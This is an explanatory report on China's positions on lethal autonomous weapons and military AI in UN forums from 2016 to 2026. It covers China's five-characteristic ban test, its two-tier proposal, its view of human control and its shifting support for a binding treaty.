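# China's positions on military AI and autonomous weapons in UN forums

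## The forums and the terms of the debate

Since the mid-2010s, governments have debated at the United Nations how to deal with weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. China has taken part throughout, and its stated position is that states should ban some of these weapons and regulate the rest. Most of the debate has taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The UN General Assembly in New York has since taken up the subject. Outside the UN, governments have met since 2023 at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover military uses of artificial intelligence more broadly. Each forum reaches decisions differently, so it is hard to compare a government's conduct across them without knowing their rules.

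### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. A loitering munition, a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over a set area until there is something to attack, can be autonomous or remotely controlled, and one airframe may be able to work both ways. According to *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), either an operator on the ground or the munition's own sensors may locate the target. The munition is autonomous when its sensors locate the target and it attacks, because nobody picked that particular target. If an operator locates the target, the munition is remotely controlled, however much of the flying it does by itself.

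The line between autonomous and automatic weapons is hard to draw. In the usual engineering sense, an automatic weapon gives a fixed response to a simple trigger, as a landmine explodes under enough weight. An autonomous weapon processes sensor data to determine whether an object is a target. Yet UNODA lists landmines among weapons with autonomous functions, alongside missile defences and sentry systems, because a mine also needs no operator once armed. A ban with a definition wide enough to include mines would cover weapons that armies have used for decades, while a ban limited to weapons that learn or adapt could leave out most of what they use now.

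An autonomous weapon can follow pre-set instructions without using AI, and much military AI never fires anything. UNODA gives the example of an image-recognition system that draws an operator's attention to objects but cannot act on them. Software that ranks possible targets for a commander or suggests a course of action belongs to the same class, which specialists call decision support. It raises its own concerns, such as a tired officer approving whatever the software recommends, but a person still decides whether to attack.

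States have no agreed legal definition of LAWS, though they are closer to one than they used to be. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. Under that wording, a system still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if a particular use of it only injures people or damages objects. The group agreed on a final characterization in September 2026, but as a working description. Turkey, for example, joined the consensus but said, according to a United Nations transcript, that it took the wording as descriptive and open to later change.

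Delegations have disagreed even over the word "lethal". *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's survey of the 2021 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reported that India, Israel and Russia insisted on keeping it. Most delegations wanted to drop it, arguing that a weapon that does not kill can still break the law of war. China includes lethality among the five characteristics it would use to identify a weapon to be banned.

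### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in 1980, and it came into force in 1983. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* explains that the main treaty is a framework of general provisions, with the actual restrictions set out in separate protocols. The five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. States do not have to join them all. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, but only 97 had accepted the protocol on explosive remnants. Any party may propose a sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, at any time, but it would bind only the states that accepted it. The 1995 protocol set a precedent for acting early by banning blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war.

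CCW parties began discussing autonomous weapons in informal meetings in 2014. In late 2016 their Review Conference, which normally meets every five years to review the treaty and set new work, created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. Every CCW party may take part, and despite the group's name, most speakers are diplomats stating national positions. In 2018 and 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use.

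The parties decide what the group works on. They give it a mandate for a limited period, then renew or rewrite it, and they argue over the verbs because these determine how close the group may come to drafting rules. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) reproduces the mandates of 2021 and 2022. Bruun gives the earlier ones, and UNODA gives the one from 2023.

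| Year | What the parties asked the group to do |
|---|---|
| 2016 | "explore and agree on possible recommendations" about options |
| 2019 | Also consider, clarify and possibly develop the existing framework of rules and practice |
| 2021 | Consider states' proposals and "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2022 | "intensify" that consideration |
| 2023 | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", again by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" |

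The 2023 wording applied until the Review Conference of November 2026. An "instrument" may be a treaty or a political declaration, and the last phrase of the mandate let states with opposing aims work on the same draft. None of the five mandates required the group to negotiate a treaty.

Every step in this process needs consensus, which in CCW practice means that the parties do not vote and a text passes only if no party objects. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts 128 parties and notes that any one of them can thwart an agreement.

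Boulanin's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, SIPRI's survey of the 2022 talks, describes how Russia, with India and Cuba, opposed most of the group's draft report in 2021, so the chair could only issue the text as a personal summary. In March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia called for the next session to be postponed, partly because sanctions prevented some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva. Delegations spent two of the five days discussing whether and how to meet, until the chair made the session informal so that the normal rules of procedure did not apply. In July the group adopted a report, but only after delegations had cut most of its substance, leaving the recommendation to "intensify" discussion. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written from the pro-treaty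 side, reports that Russia's refusal was enough to remove the word "negotiate" at the November 2026 Review Conference.

The CCW's consensus rule protects every government from being outvoted, which is a large part of the forum's appeal to military powers. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, India defends the forum because it brings those powers together with a wider membership. South Korea made much the same case. Even clear and strict rules might change little on a battlefield if the main producers of autonomous weapons had no part in writing them. Austria showed the rule's drawback when it complained at the meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the expert group's text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost.

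Consensus also makes a country's record difficult to interpret. Joining a consensus may show only that a government could tolerate the text, as Turkey's reservations illustrate. And when one state openly blocks a proposal, others with the same objection can stay silent and avoid any diplomatic consequences for the result.

### Votes in New York and endorsements at REAIM

Unlike the Geneva talks, the General Assembly decides by majority vote. All 193 UN members have a vote, and a majority can adopt a resolution over any state's objections. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly. A government can vote for, vote against or abstain, and it can give its reasons in a recorded statement called an explanation of vote. The Assembly's votes therefore leave a dated record of which states supported which resolutions, which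 Geneva seldom produces.

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority vote, but under the UN Charter its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. In resolution 79/75, the Assembly "calls upon" states outside the CCW to join it, but a state that stays out breaks no obligation. A vote in favour therefore commits a government politically at most. Resolutions can still lead to talks, as when UN members held consultations on autonomous weapons under resolution 79/62. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that the chair of the Geneva group presented the group's work there.

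The Assembly can also vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, which gives governments tired of the veto in Geneva a way around it. Such a treaty binds only the states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. Russia called talks in other forums counterproductive at the September 2026 meeting, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but cautioned in the same speech against moving the subject out of the CCW, so the dispute over forums does not simply divide supporters of a treaty from its opponents.

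The REAIM summits cover decision-support software and other military AI as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series, with a first summit in The Hague in February 2023 and a second in Seoul in September 2024. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend alongside governments. The host countries prepare a closing text with other governments, and each state then chooses whether to endorse it. Endorsement creates no legal duty. There are no votes or vetoes, so a state that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it without giving a reason, but it cannot stop the others from adopting it.

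### What to ban, and whether the rules should bind

Much of the debate has settled on what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate all the others. By 2022, Boulanin found, most states could accept it as one possible way forward, and even the United States, which preferred a list of good practices, acknowledged that the approach might be compatible with such a list. UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the approach in 2023, asking states to conclude a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), and regulate the rest. Among other things, IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect.

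The expert group's draft of December 2025 shows what each tier might contain. It would prohibit LAWS that are indiscriminate by nature, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that forces cannot otherwise use in compliance with IHL. For other systems, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. Under the draft, forces should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys or disables it. The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention.

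Agreement on two tiers settles little until states say where the line between them falls. IHL already forbids the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A ban limited to those weapons mostly restates existing law, though it can clarify the law and add duties, such as not to manufacture or stockpile them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and states such as Argentina would go much further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and Chile and Mexico have recommended constant human supervision. In 2021, France and Germany inspired a proposal to ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could sort real weapons by their degree of autonomy. This doubt is relevant to China, which has made full autonomy another of its five characteristics.

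A state can support or oppose binding rules whatever its view of the tiers. A legally binding instrument, such as a new CCW protocol, obliges the states that join it. The draft "Protocol VI" that Argentina, the Philippines and others submitted in 2022 would have required its parties to meet every year and report on their compliance. Voluntary rules leave implementation to each government. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed voluntary principles that year for each country to apply as appropriate within its national system.

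The United States argued that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on what the rules should say before deciding their legal status. Supporters of a treaty replied that the CCW exists to codify the law of war, so the group should aim for binding rules from the outset. This disagreement reflects a deeper one about whether existing law is enough. Austria, Brazil and the ICRC have argued that IHL requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered in 2021 that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement, and that handing some tasks to machines might improve compliance. A treaty requiring human control would therefore clarify existing law on the first view but add a new restriction on the second.

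Most states want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 120 in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), and its later tally, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, dates from the November 2026 conference. Russia and the United States lead the opposition. Russia sees no need for new restrictions, while the United States wants the legal and technical content worked out first. China does not fit neatly into either group. Boulanin placed China's 2022 working paper among the proposals that backed a two-tier approach without expressly calling for a treaty, along with one from Finland, France, Germany and four other European states.

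## Which weapons China would ban: the papers of 2018 and 2022

China has described the weapons it would ban in two papers for the Geneva expert group, a position paper of April 2018 and a working paper of July 2022. Both list the same five characteristics of these weapons. The second paper, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), whose official UN version is dated 9 August, also proposes prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. Later accounts often attribute this proposal to the 2018 paper. However, Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, analysed that paper within days of its release and reported a definition of LAWS, with no division into classes.

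### The five characteristics

The wording of the list hardly changed between the two papers:

- Lethality means that the weapon carries a large enough payload, and has the means, to kill.
- Autonomy means that no human intervenes or has control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect means that the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
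- Evolution means that the weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

Some of these criteria are harder to meet than their names suggest. Autonomy, for instance, has to cover the whole task. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), delegates pointed out that a machine can be only semi-autonomous overall and still be highly autonomous in its critical functions, such as selecting and attacking a target. If an operator steers a drone to the battlefield and the drone then chooses what to attack, a person has intervened in the task, so the drone arguably lacks autonomy in China's sense.

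China's idea of indiscriminate effect is also narrower than the legal one. Under the law of war, an attack is indiscriminate if, among other things, the attacker uses a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target. A weapon that often mistakes buses for tanks might well break that rule. But it would not fit China's wording, which covers only weapons that attack "regardless of" the target, because it still responds to what its sensors detect.

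Whether a weapon is capable of "evolution" depends on what somebody expected of it, and China does not specify whose expectations count. A developer who expected a weapon to learn widely could argue that nothing it learned was unexpected. It is also unclear whether the term covers software that stores information from one mission and uses it on the next without changing the underlying model. China acknowledged part of the problem in 2022, when it asked for "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

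Russia, Poland, Ireland, and Estonia with Finland also offered definitions or categories of these weapons in 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. According to the chair's summary, which names no countries, delegates also discussed whether a "stop button" should matter and whether a self-learning machine might redefine its own targets. They left most of these questions for later.

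### From a definition to two classes

In 2018 China used the five characteristics to define which weapons counted as LAWS. As Kania read the definition, it excluded any weapon with a failsafe for shutting it down, so rules on LAWS would not have applied to such a weapon. In 2022 China asked the expert group to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", a much larger category, and used the five characteristics only to identify the weapons to ban. A munition that its operator can recall would therefore have fallen outside the 2018 definition, but it is among the weapons that China now says states should regulate.

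China gives several reasons for keeping the ban narrow. It argues that the technology has both civilian and military uses, so a broader discussion would cause more disagreement and make any outcome harder to reach. It also says that the CCW does not exist to prohibit all conventional weapons. China divides an attack into a "killing chain" of observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy in some of these links need not make a weapon indiscriminate. It sees no humanitarian concern in a reconnaissance drone that flies itself but plays no part in killing. It concludes that a general ban could weaken states' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology peacefully.

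In China's view, an acceptable weapon may have a high degree of autonomy, but it must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. Forces must be able to use it in a secure, reliable and manageable way, and in line with the IHL principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Precaution requires them to take feasible steps to spare civilians. China also wants training for the people who develop and use such weapons.

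Each country would decide how to implement these conditions "based on their own national situation". China's second tier therefore resembles the voluntary principles that the United States and five allies proposed that year.

In the 2022 paper, China also asked the expert group to draw distinctions that the five characteristics do not use. It wanted the group to separate remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, and to distinguish offensive from defensive autonomous weapons and anti-equipment from anti-personnel ones. China said this would help countries, especially developing ones, understand the technology, and it proposed no separate rules for the different types.

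The distinctions would matter a lot if states attached rules to them. A ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles is defensive and attacks equipment, so it would benefit from lighter rules for either type of weapon. In 2018, delegates heard about a similar system that defends against rockets, artillery and mortars and needs high levels of automation to react fast enough. But offence and defence are hard to separate, since an army can put the same sentry gun on its own border or on ground it has just captured. The distinction between people and equipment is easier to apply, although an attack on a vehicle usually kills whoever is inside. China does not base its ban on either distinction. Under the 2022 conditions, a weapon that targets people can be acceptable if it respects the law and someone can suspend it.

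### What China means by human control

China's main condition for an acceptable weapon is human control, which it defines loosely. The most concrete requirement is that people can suspend the weapon at any time, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already urged in a 2021 paper on military AI. China does not require a person to approve each attack. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), compares this to "on the loop" supervision, in which an operator watches and can step in, rather than "in the loop" approval, in which the weapon cannot attack without permission. Mako also says China demands "meaningful human control". Many supporters of a treaty use that phrase, but it does not appear in the 2022 paper.

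Even so, the power to suspend a weapon at any time is a strict condition if taken literally. An operator needs a working communication link to stop a weapon, and a capable enemy will try to jam that link. Some delegates argued in 2018 that the chain of command must keep a link with the weapon, "even if intermittent". China's wording does not allow for interruptions. But China also asks countries to take account of "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they choose their measures, and a government could use that to excuse a lost link.

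China has its own reasons to want control over its weapons. Kania argued that the Chinese military values centralised command and hesitates to give even human subordinates much freedom, so it would be unlikely to release a weapon it could not direct. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies the primacy of human control led by the Communist Party as one of three principles in the country's domestic debate. These findings make China's commitment to controllable weapons easier to believe, but they do not show that a person would judge each target, because leaders can keep close control of a force whose weapons select their own targets.

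### Whether a weapon must show all five

Critics, including Mako, read China's test as cumulative, so that a weapon lacking even one characteristic would not be banned. The text gives good grounds for this reading. China describes weapons "with all of the five characteristics" as clearly "anti-human" and suggests a treaty on them, modelled on the protocol on blinding lasers, but it suggests none for weapons with only three or four.

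The sentence that introduces the list is looser. In it, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. This could mean that the list is open and that a weapon might need only a few of the characteristics to be unacceptable. The phrase could equally narrow the ban. If unacceptable weapons have these five characteristics and others, any sixth that states agreed on would be one more condition for a weapon to meet.

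China's description of acceptable weapons provides a better argument for a wider ban. China asks states to sort autonomous weapons into two categories, acceptable and unacceptable, and says people must be able to suspend every acceptable weapon at any time. A weapon that nobody can suspend therefore falls outside the acceptable category. If the two categories cover all autonomous weapons, that weapon must be unacceptable, even if it does not learn and chooses its targets carefully. But if only weapons with all five characteristics are unacceptable, it belongs to neither category. China's paper does not resolve this. The cumulative reading is still more likely, because China proposes a treaty only for weapons with all five.

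If fewer than all five characteristics were enough for a ban, its scope would depend on which ones were required. Lethality alone cannot be sufficient, since it would ban every armed system under discussion. Lethality and the impossibility of termination together would ban any lethal autonomous weapon that cannot be called off. A test that required any four of the five could cover even anti-personnel mines, which lack only evolution. They can kill, need no operator once armed, usually have no off switch, and explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. China has never joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

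### Three weapons under the test

This illustration uses three invented weapons, all of which carry explosives. A loitering munition picks its own targets from a list of military vehicles, but its operator can recall it. A drone attacks only one class of vehicle, such as rocket launchers, but nobody can recall it after launch. A learning weapon changes its behaviour as it operates, attacks anything it encounters and has no off switch.

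| | Loitering munition | Drone without recall | Learning weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indiscriminate effect | No | No | Yes |
| Evolution | No | No | Yes |
| Result if a ban needs all five | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| Result if lethality and autonomy are enough | Arguable | Banned | Banned |
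| Result if lethality and impossibility of termination are enough | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Meets China's conditions for an acceptable weapon | Possibly | No | No |

The munition selects and attacks targets by itself, but its operator can recall it, so whether it is autonomous is arguable. China's definition covers only weapons with no human control at any stage, so the munition probably falls outside it because of the recall command. Whether the munition is acceptable then depends on how well it recognises vehicles and where its operator sends it.

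The two readings of China's paper give different results for the drone. It has three of the five characteristics, so the cumulative test, which requires all five, does not ban it, but it fails China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. Armed forces have good reason to want such a drone because it would keep working when an enemy jammed its communications.

Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar signals, is fully autonomous according to its manufacturer, and Eurasia Review's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists China among its importers. Because the Harpy attacks only radars, the cumulative test would not ban it. Delegates in 2018 discussed an underwater vessel then in development, which would compare sonar readings with a ship registry and hold back or divert its torpedoes when it detected a civilian ship. The test would not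 ban this vessel either, even if nobody could recall it.

### The case against the ban, and the reply from Chinese delegates

Kania objected in 2018 that a ban on weapons with all these characteristics could be symbolic, and could implicitly legitimise fully autonomous weapons that lacked one of them. Commanders have little use for a weapon that might attack friendly troops and that nobody can switch off, so a government gives up very little by renouncing it. The Chinese military's own 2011 dictionary described AI weapons much more broadly, as weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which would cover all but the most indiscriminate weapons.

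The legal objection is more damaging. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, China's ban covers only indiscriminate weapons, which are already unlawful, and the other four characteristics narrow it to some of those weapons. A new treaty could still add a ban on transfer, as the protocol on blinding lasers, China's model, forbids states to transfer the weapons as well as to use them. But that protocol does not forbid developing or producing them, and in April 2018 China called for a ban only on use.

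The weapons outside the ban could do serious harm. Mako argues that they may fail to tell civilians from combatants in cluttered surroundings, and that responsibility is harder to assign when a person plays only a limited part in an attack. China's conditions for acceptable weapons address the first problem in principle, but they leave each government to judge whether its own weapons comply.

Chinese delegates dispute that their definition is narrow. For *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) interviewed delegates to the expert group, who expected rapid technical progress to produce weapons with no human oversight soon, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. On this view, a ban should come before the weapons do, as it did with blinding lasers.

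This is a fair answer to the complaint that the ban covers only imaginary weapons, but it does not address the legal objection. It is also hard to reconcile with a cumulative test, which bans only weapons that have every listed characteristic. A weapon with no human oversight has autonomy but may lack the other characteristics. China's test would not ban such a weapon built by the United States if it attacked only military vehicles and did not learn. Delegates who worry about these weapons have reason to want fewer conditions.

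Qiao-Franco and Bode call China's understanding of LAWS narrow and attribute this to competing pressures within China from economic policy, science, defence and diplomacy. Kania put more weight on deliberate ambiguity, which would let China side with supporters of a ban while it developed its own weapons. The 2022 text is consistent with both explanations.

### Where others would draw the line

The ICRC has proposed a very different ban from China's. Since 2021 it has urged states to prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the targets, area, duration and scale of use, as well as human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

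The learning weapon in the illustration would fall under the ICRC's ban on unpredictable systems, and under its other ban whenever it targeted people. The drone attacks only vehicles, so it might avoid both bans, but the rule on timely intervention would probably require its makers to add a recall command. The loitering munition would be lawful, within limits, as long as its target list contained only vehicles. If its operators added people, the ICRC would ban it, but China could still accept it.

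The ICRC's concern with unpredictability overlaps with China's concern about evolution but is broader. A weapon that learns nothing after launch can still be unpredictable if nobody understands how its image recognition works. The wider ban is also politically harder because it would rule out anti-personnel weapons that some armed forces want. China's warning about legitimate defence applies more strongly to it than to a ban on weapons nobody needs.

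Other proposals avoid lists of technical traits. In a 2023 statement to the expert group, the UK described a first tier of weapons whose characteristics make lawful use impossible, and a second for which the context and conditions of use matter. It added that the group's conclusions must withstand rapid technical change. China's list is more vulnerable to such change, particularly where the list depends on what people expect a machine to learn.

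The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also sets separate limits on deactivation and on changes of mission, which China combines. Under the draft, a weapon that nobody can stop is a problem even if it never learns. According to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the ICRC told the group in March 2026 that its text should add specific measures for autonomous weapons as well as restate existing law. A cumulative ban like the one China proposes would add few such measures.

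### China's test in 2025 and 2026

The published record shows no change in China's test. Writing for the Lieber Institute, Mako found that China still required a weapon to meet all five criteria through the 2025 sessions, and had neither submitted a new working paper nor shifted its rhetoric by early 2026. In a November 2025 paper for the CCW parties, China (2025) restated general principles, such as putting people at the centre and minimising collateral casualties, and referred to its earlier position papers. UNODA lists working papers from Egypt, Turkey and the ICRC, among others, for the 2026 sessions, but none from China.

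A delegation may have made concessions that its papers don't record. Much of the bargaining in 2026 was in informal consultations, some of them closed to civil society. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final session's opening, the chair mentions several rounds in June and August alone.

China accepted a broader description of the weapons under discussion than it had offered in 2018. A weapon can fit the characterization in the December 2025 draft even if its operator can stop it, it discriminates between targets and it never learns. China could have blocked the final version in September 2026 but did not. Because the group adopted that version only as a working description, however, China can still argue that a ban should cover only weapons with all five characteristics.

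## How far China supports a treaty: the Geneva talks from 2016 to 2026

China first backed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2016 and still supports one in principle. Over the following decade, it changed its position on what the protocol should cover and when states should negotiate it.

| Date | China on binding rules | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Supports a protocol on the use of LAWS | States must first agree on definition and scope |
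| April 2018, position paper | Does not mention a protocol | Asks states to consider existing legal norms |
| 13 April 2018, statement | Wants to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons | Ban covers use only |
| July 2022 | Proposes a legal instrument against "unacceptable" weapons | Each country regulates the others itself |
| October 2025 | Supports negotiating a binding instrument | "When the conditions are mature" |
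| November 2025 | Does not mention a treaty on LAWS | Expert group should continue its discussions |
| September 2026 | Favours new rules for emerging technologies | Next mandate must be "mutually acceptable" |

### From a protocol to a ban on use

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), written for the Review Conference that created the expert group, China argued that existing law left a gap. It doubted that autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, and called them "incapable of proportionate decisions", meaning that they could not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It also expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable. Governments are supposed to check whether new weapons are lawful, but China pointed out that these reviews differ between states and have no binding force. It therefore supported a protocol like the one on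 blinding lasers, whereas Russia considered existing law sufficient.

China limited its support from the start. It called agreement on definition and scope a "precondition" for discussing anything else and dismissed "meaningful human control" as too vague to replace a strict definition of the human role. The protocol it had in mind would deal with "issues related to the use of LAWS", which left out development and production.

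The objections China raised in 2016 apply to more weapons than the ban it later proposed would cover. If machines cannot make proportionate decisions, that is a problem for any weapon that picks its own targets near civilians, including some that China called acceptable in 2022. China's 2022 conditions require forces to respect proportionality and to be able to suspend the weapon, so China could reply that human control supplies the judgement the machine lacks. But the conditions do not require a person to approve each attack, and an operator watching several weapons at once may not have time to judge every strike.

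China's next paper, submitted in April 2018, left out the protocol and, as Kania noted, asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". Days later, on 13 April, its delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate and conclude a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked for details, China said the ban would cover use but not development or production, according to *Report on Activities*, the campaign's account of the session (Wareham 2018).

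France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected new law at that session. China was therefore the only permanent member of the UN Security Council to support it. China risked little by doing so, since any of the other four could block negotiations under the CCW's consensus rule.

### What a ban on use leaves free

A full ban, such as the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use a weapon. Under a ban on use alone, a government could design a fully autonomous weapon, test it, build thousands and keep them ready for war without breaking the rule until it used one. Taken literally, "use only" would also permit exports, which the protocol on blinding lasers forbids.

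One practical argument for the narrower rule is that autonomy depends largely on software, so an inspector would struggle to tell a remotely controlled munition from an identical one that selects its own targets. A ban on development might also restrict civilian research, and China warned in its 2018 paper against any outcome that could impede AI. An attack at least leaves evidence, although investigators might still be unable to establish whether a person chose the target.

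But a ban on use is fragile while the weapons exist. Governments have good reason to build them if they know their rivals have them, and to use them if they are losing a war. The 1925 ban on the use of chemical weapons is a precedent. Many states kept stockpiles and reserved the right to retaliate, and a second treaty was needed in 1993 to outlaw possession.

### Strategic ambiguity and China's weapons

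On the day of China's announcement in Geneva, its air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, which would also explore new ways of fighting with them. Kania interpreted China's policy as strategic ambiguity that kept its military options open, and argued that the Geneva position was unlikely to stop China building such weapons.

Kania had other reasons for suspicion. The Chinese military has a concept of "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict and discredit an adversary. A campaign for a ban might put more pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion matters more to the armed forces. China had also reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security in 2017, while developing its own offensive cyber capabilities.

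The contest is good evidence that China wanted to keep developing autonomous systems, but weaker evidence of bad faith, because China's delegation had said openly that its ban would allow this. A swarm can also fly and coordinate by itself without deciding what to attack, so even a fully autonomous swarm is not necessarily a fully autonomous weapon. The military's views on legal warfare suggest a motive, but they do not show why the diplomats acted as they did. Kania also cited research by Iain Johnston, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, which found that China had accepted some arms control treaties that constrained it.

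Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, said that China was developing many of the autonomous capabilities its proposed ban would not cover, but did not name a particular weapon. As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of its new weapons. Mako found that China, much like other major powers, discloses very little about these reviews. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check how much control a Chinese operator has over a given weapon.

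In October 2025, China also urged countries to show restraint in developing AI weapons. The appeal creates no obligation, and China did not propose adding development to its ban.

### "When the conditions are mature"

By 2024 China had limited its support for a binding instrument to "when conditions are ripe", according to a statement from that year quoted by Mako. A year later, its delegation told the General Assembly's First Committee that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that it supported negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first seek consensus on "working characterisations" of the weapons and on the scope of the regulation.

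A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW parties, dated 27 November, repeated only the point about the forum and did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons. It described the CCW as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations", which is almost the wording of the expert group's first mandate, from 2016. By November 2025 the group had spent two years drafting elements of an instrument.

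The omission may not mean much. China's paper was short, covered the whole convention and gave much of its space to demining. China also wrote it for a minor meeting. According to Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, the meeting lasted one day instead of the planned three and focused on administrative and procedural decisions.

China has reasonable grounds for caution. Without a definition, a government cannot know which of its weapons a treaty would outlaw, and a very broad definition might include missile defences. A treaty would limit the weapons China might face only if the other major powers joined it. Mako says China prefers the CCW because those powers take part in it. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules, so China could accept strict limits that neither of them adopts. China says it aims to balance legitimate security needs with humanitarian concerns.

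Supporters of a treaty dispute that definitions must come first. The *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a treaty, points out that negotiators defined cluster munitions only at the end of their talks. States also signed the Biological Weapons Convention while they still disagreed about which agents and toxins counted as weapons-grade. The guide calls the demand for a definition a "red herring" used by some governments that do not want a treaty.

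China, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, so its example does not resolve China's concern about the major powers. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better precedent because all three joined it. The Soviet Union still violated it by running a large secret weapons programme, though this was due more to the lack of inspections than to the lack of definitions.

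Settling the definition first is also difficult because how broad a definition a government will accept depends on what the rules would do to the weapons it covers. Many governments could accept a broad definition if it led only to a duty to train operators, but far fewer could if it led to a ban. In its own papers, for example, China offered a very narrow definition in 2018, then agreed to discuss a much larger class of weapons in 2022, once it had separated those to ban from those to regulate. Negotiating the rules and the definition together might therefore bring agreement sooner.

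### What would count as mature

China has named two things that states should agree on before they negotiate. The first is a working characterization, and agreement on it is easier to assess than agreement on the second. The expert group's characterization of September 2026 is only a working description, but China had asked for no more than that. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told CCW parties that it provided a common understanding of the subject and should remain useful for years. China would now find it hard to argue that this condition is unmet.

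States are further from agreeing on scope. The group's report affirms that international humanitarian law applies, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risk, but states still disagree about which weapons to ban and which to regulate. After the Review Conference in November, its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, described settling this as work for the next two years, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express.

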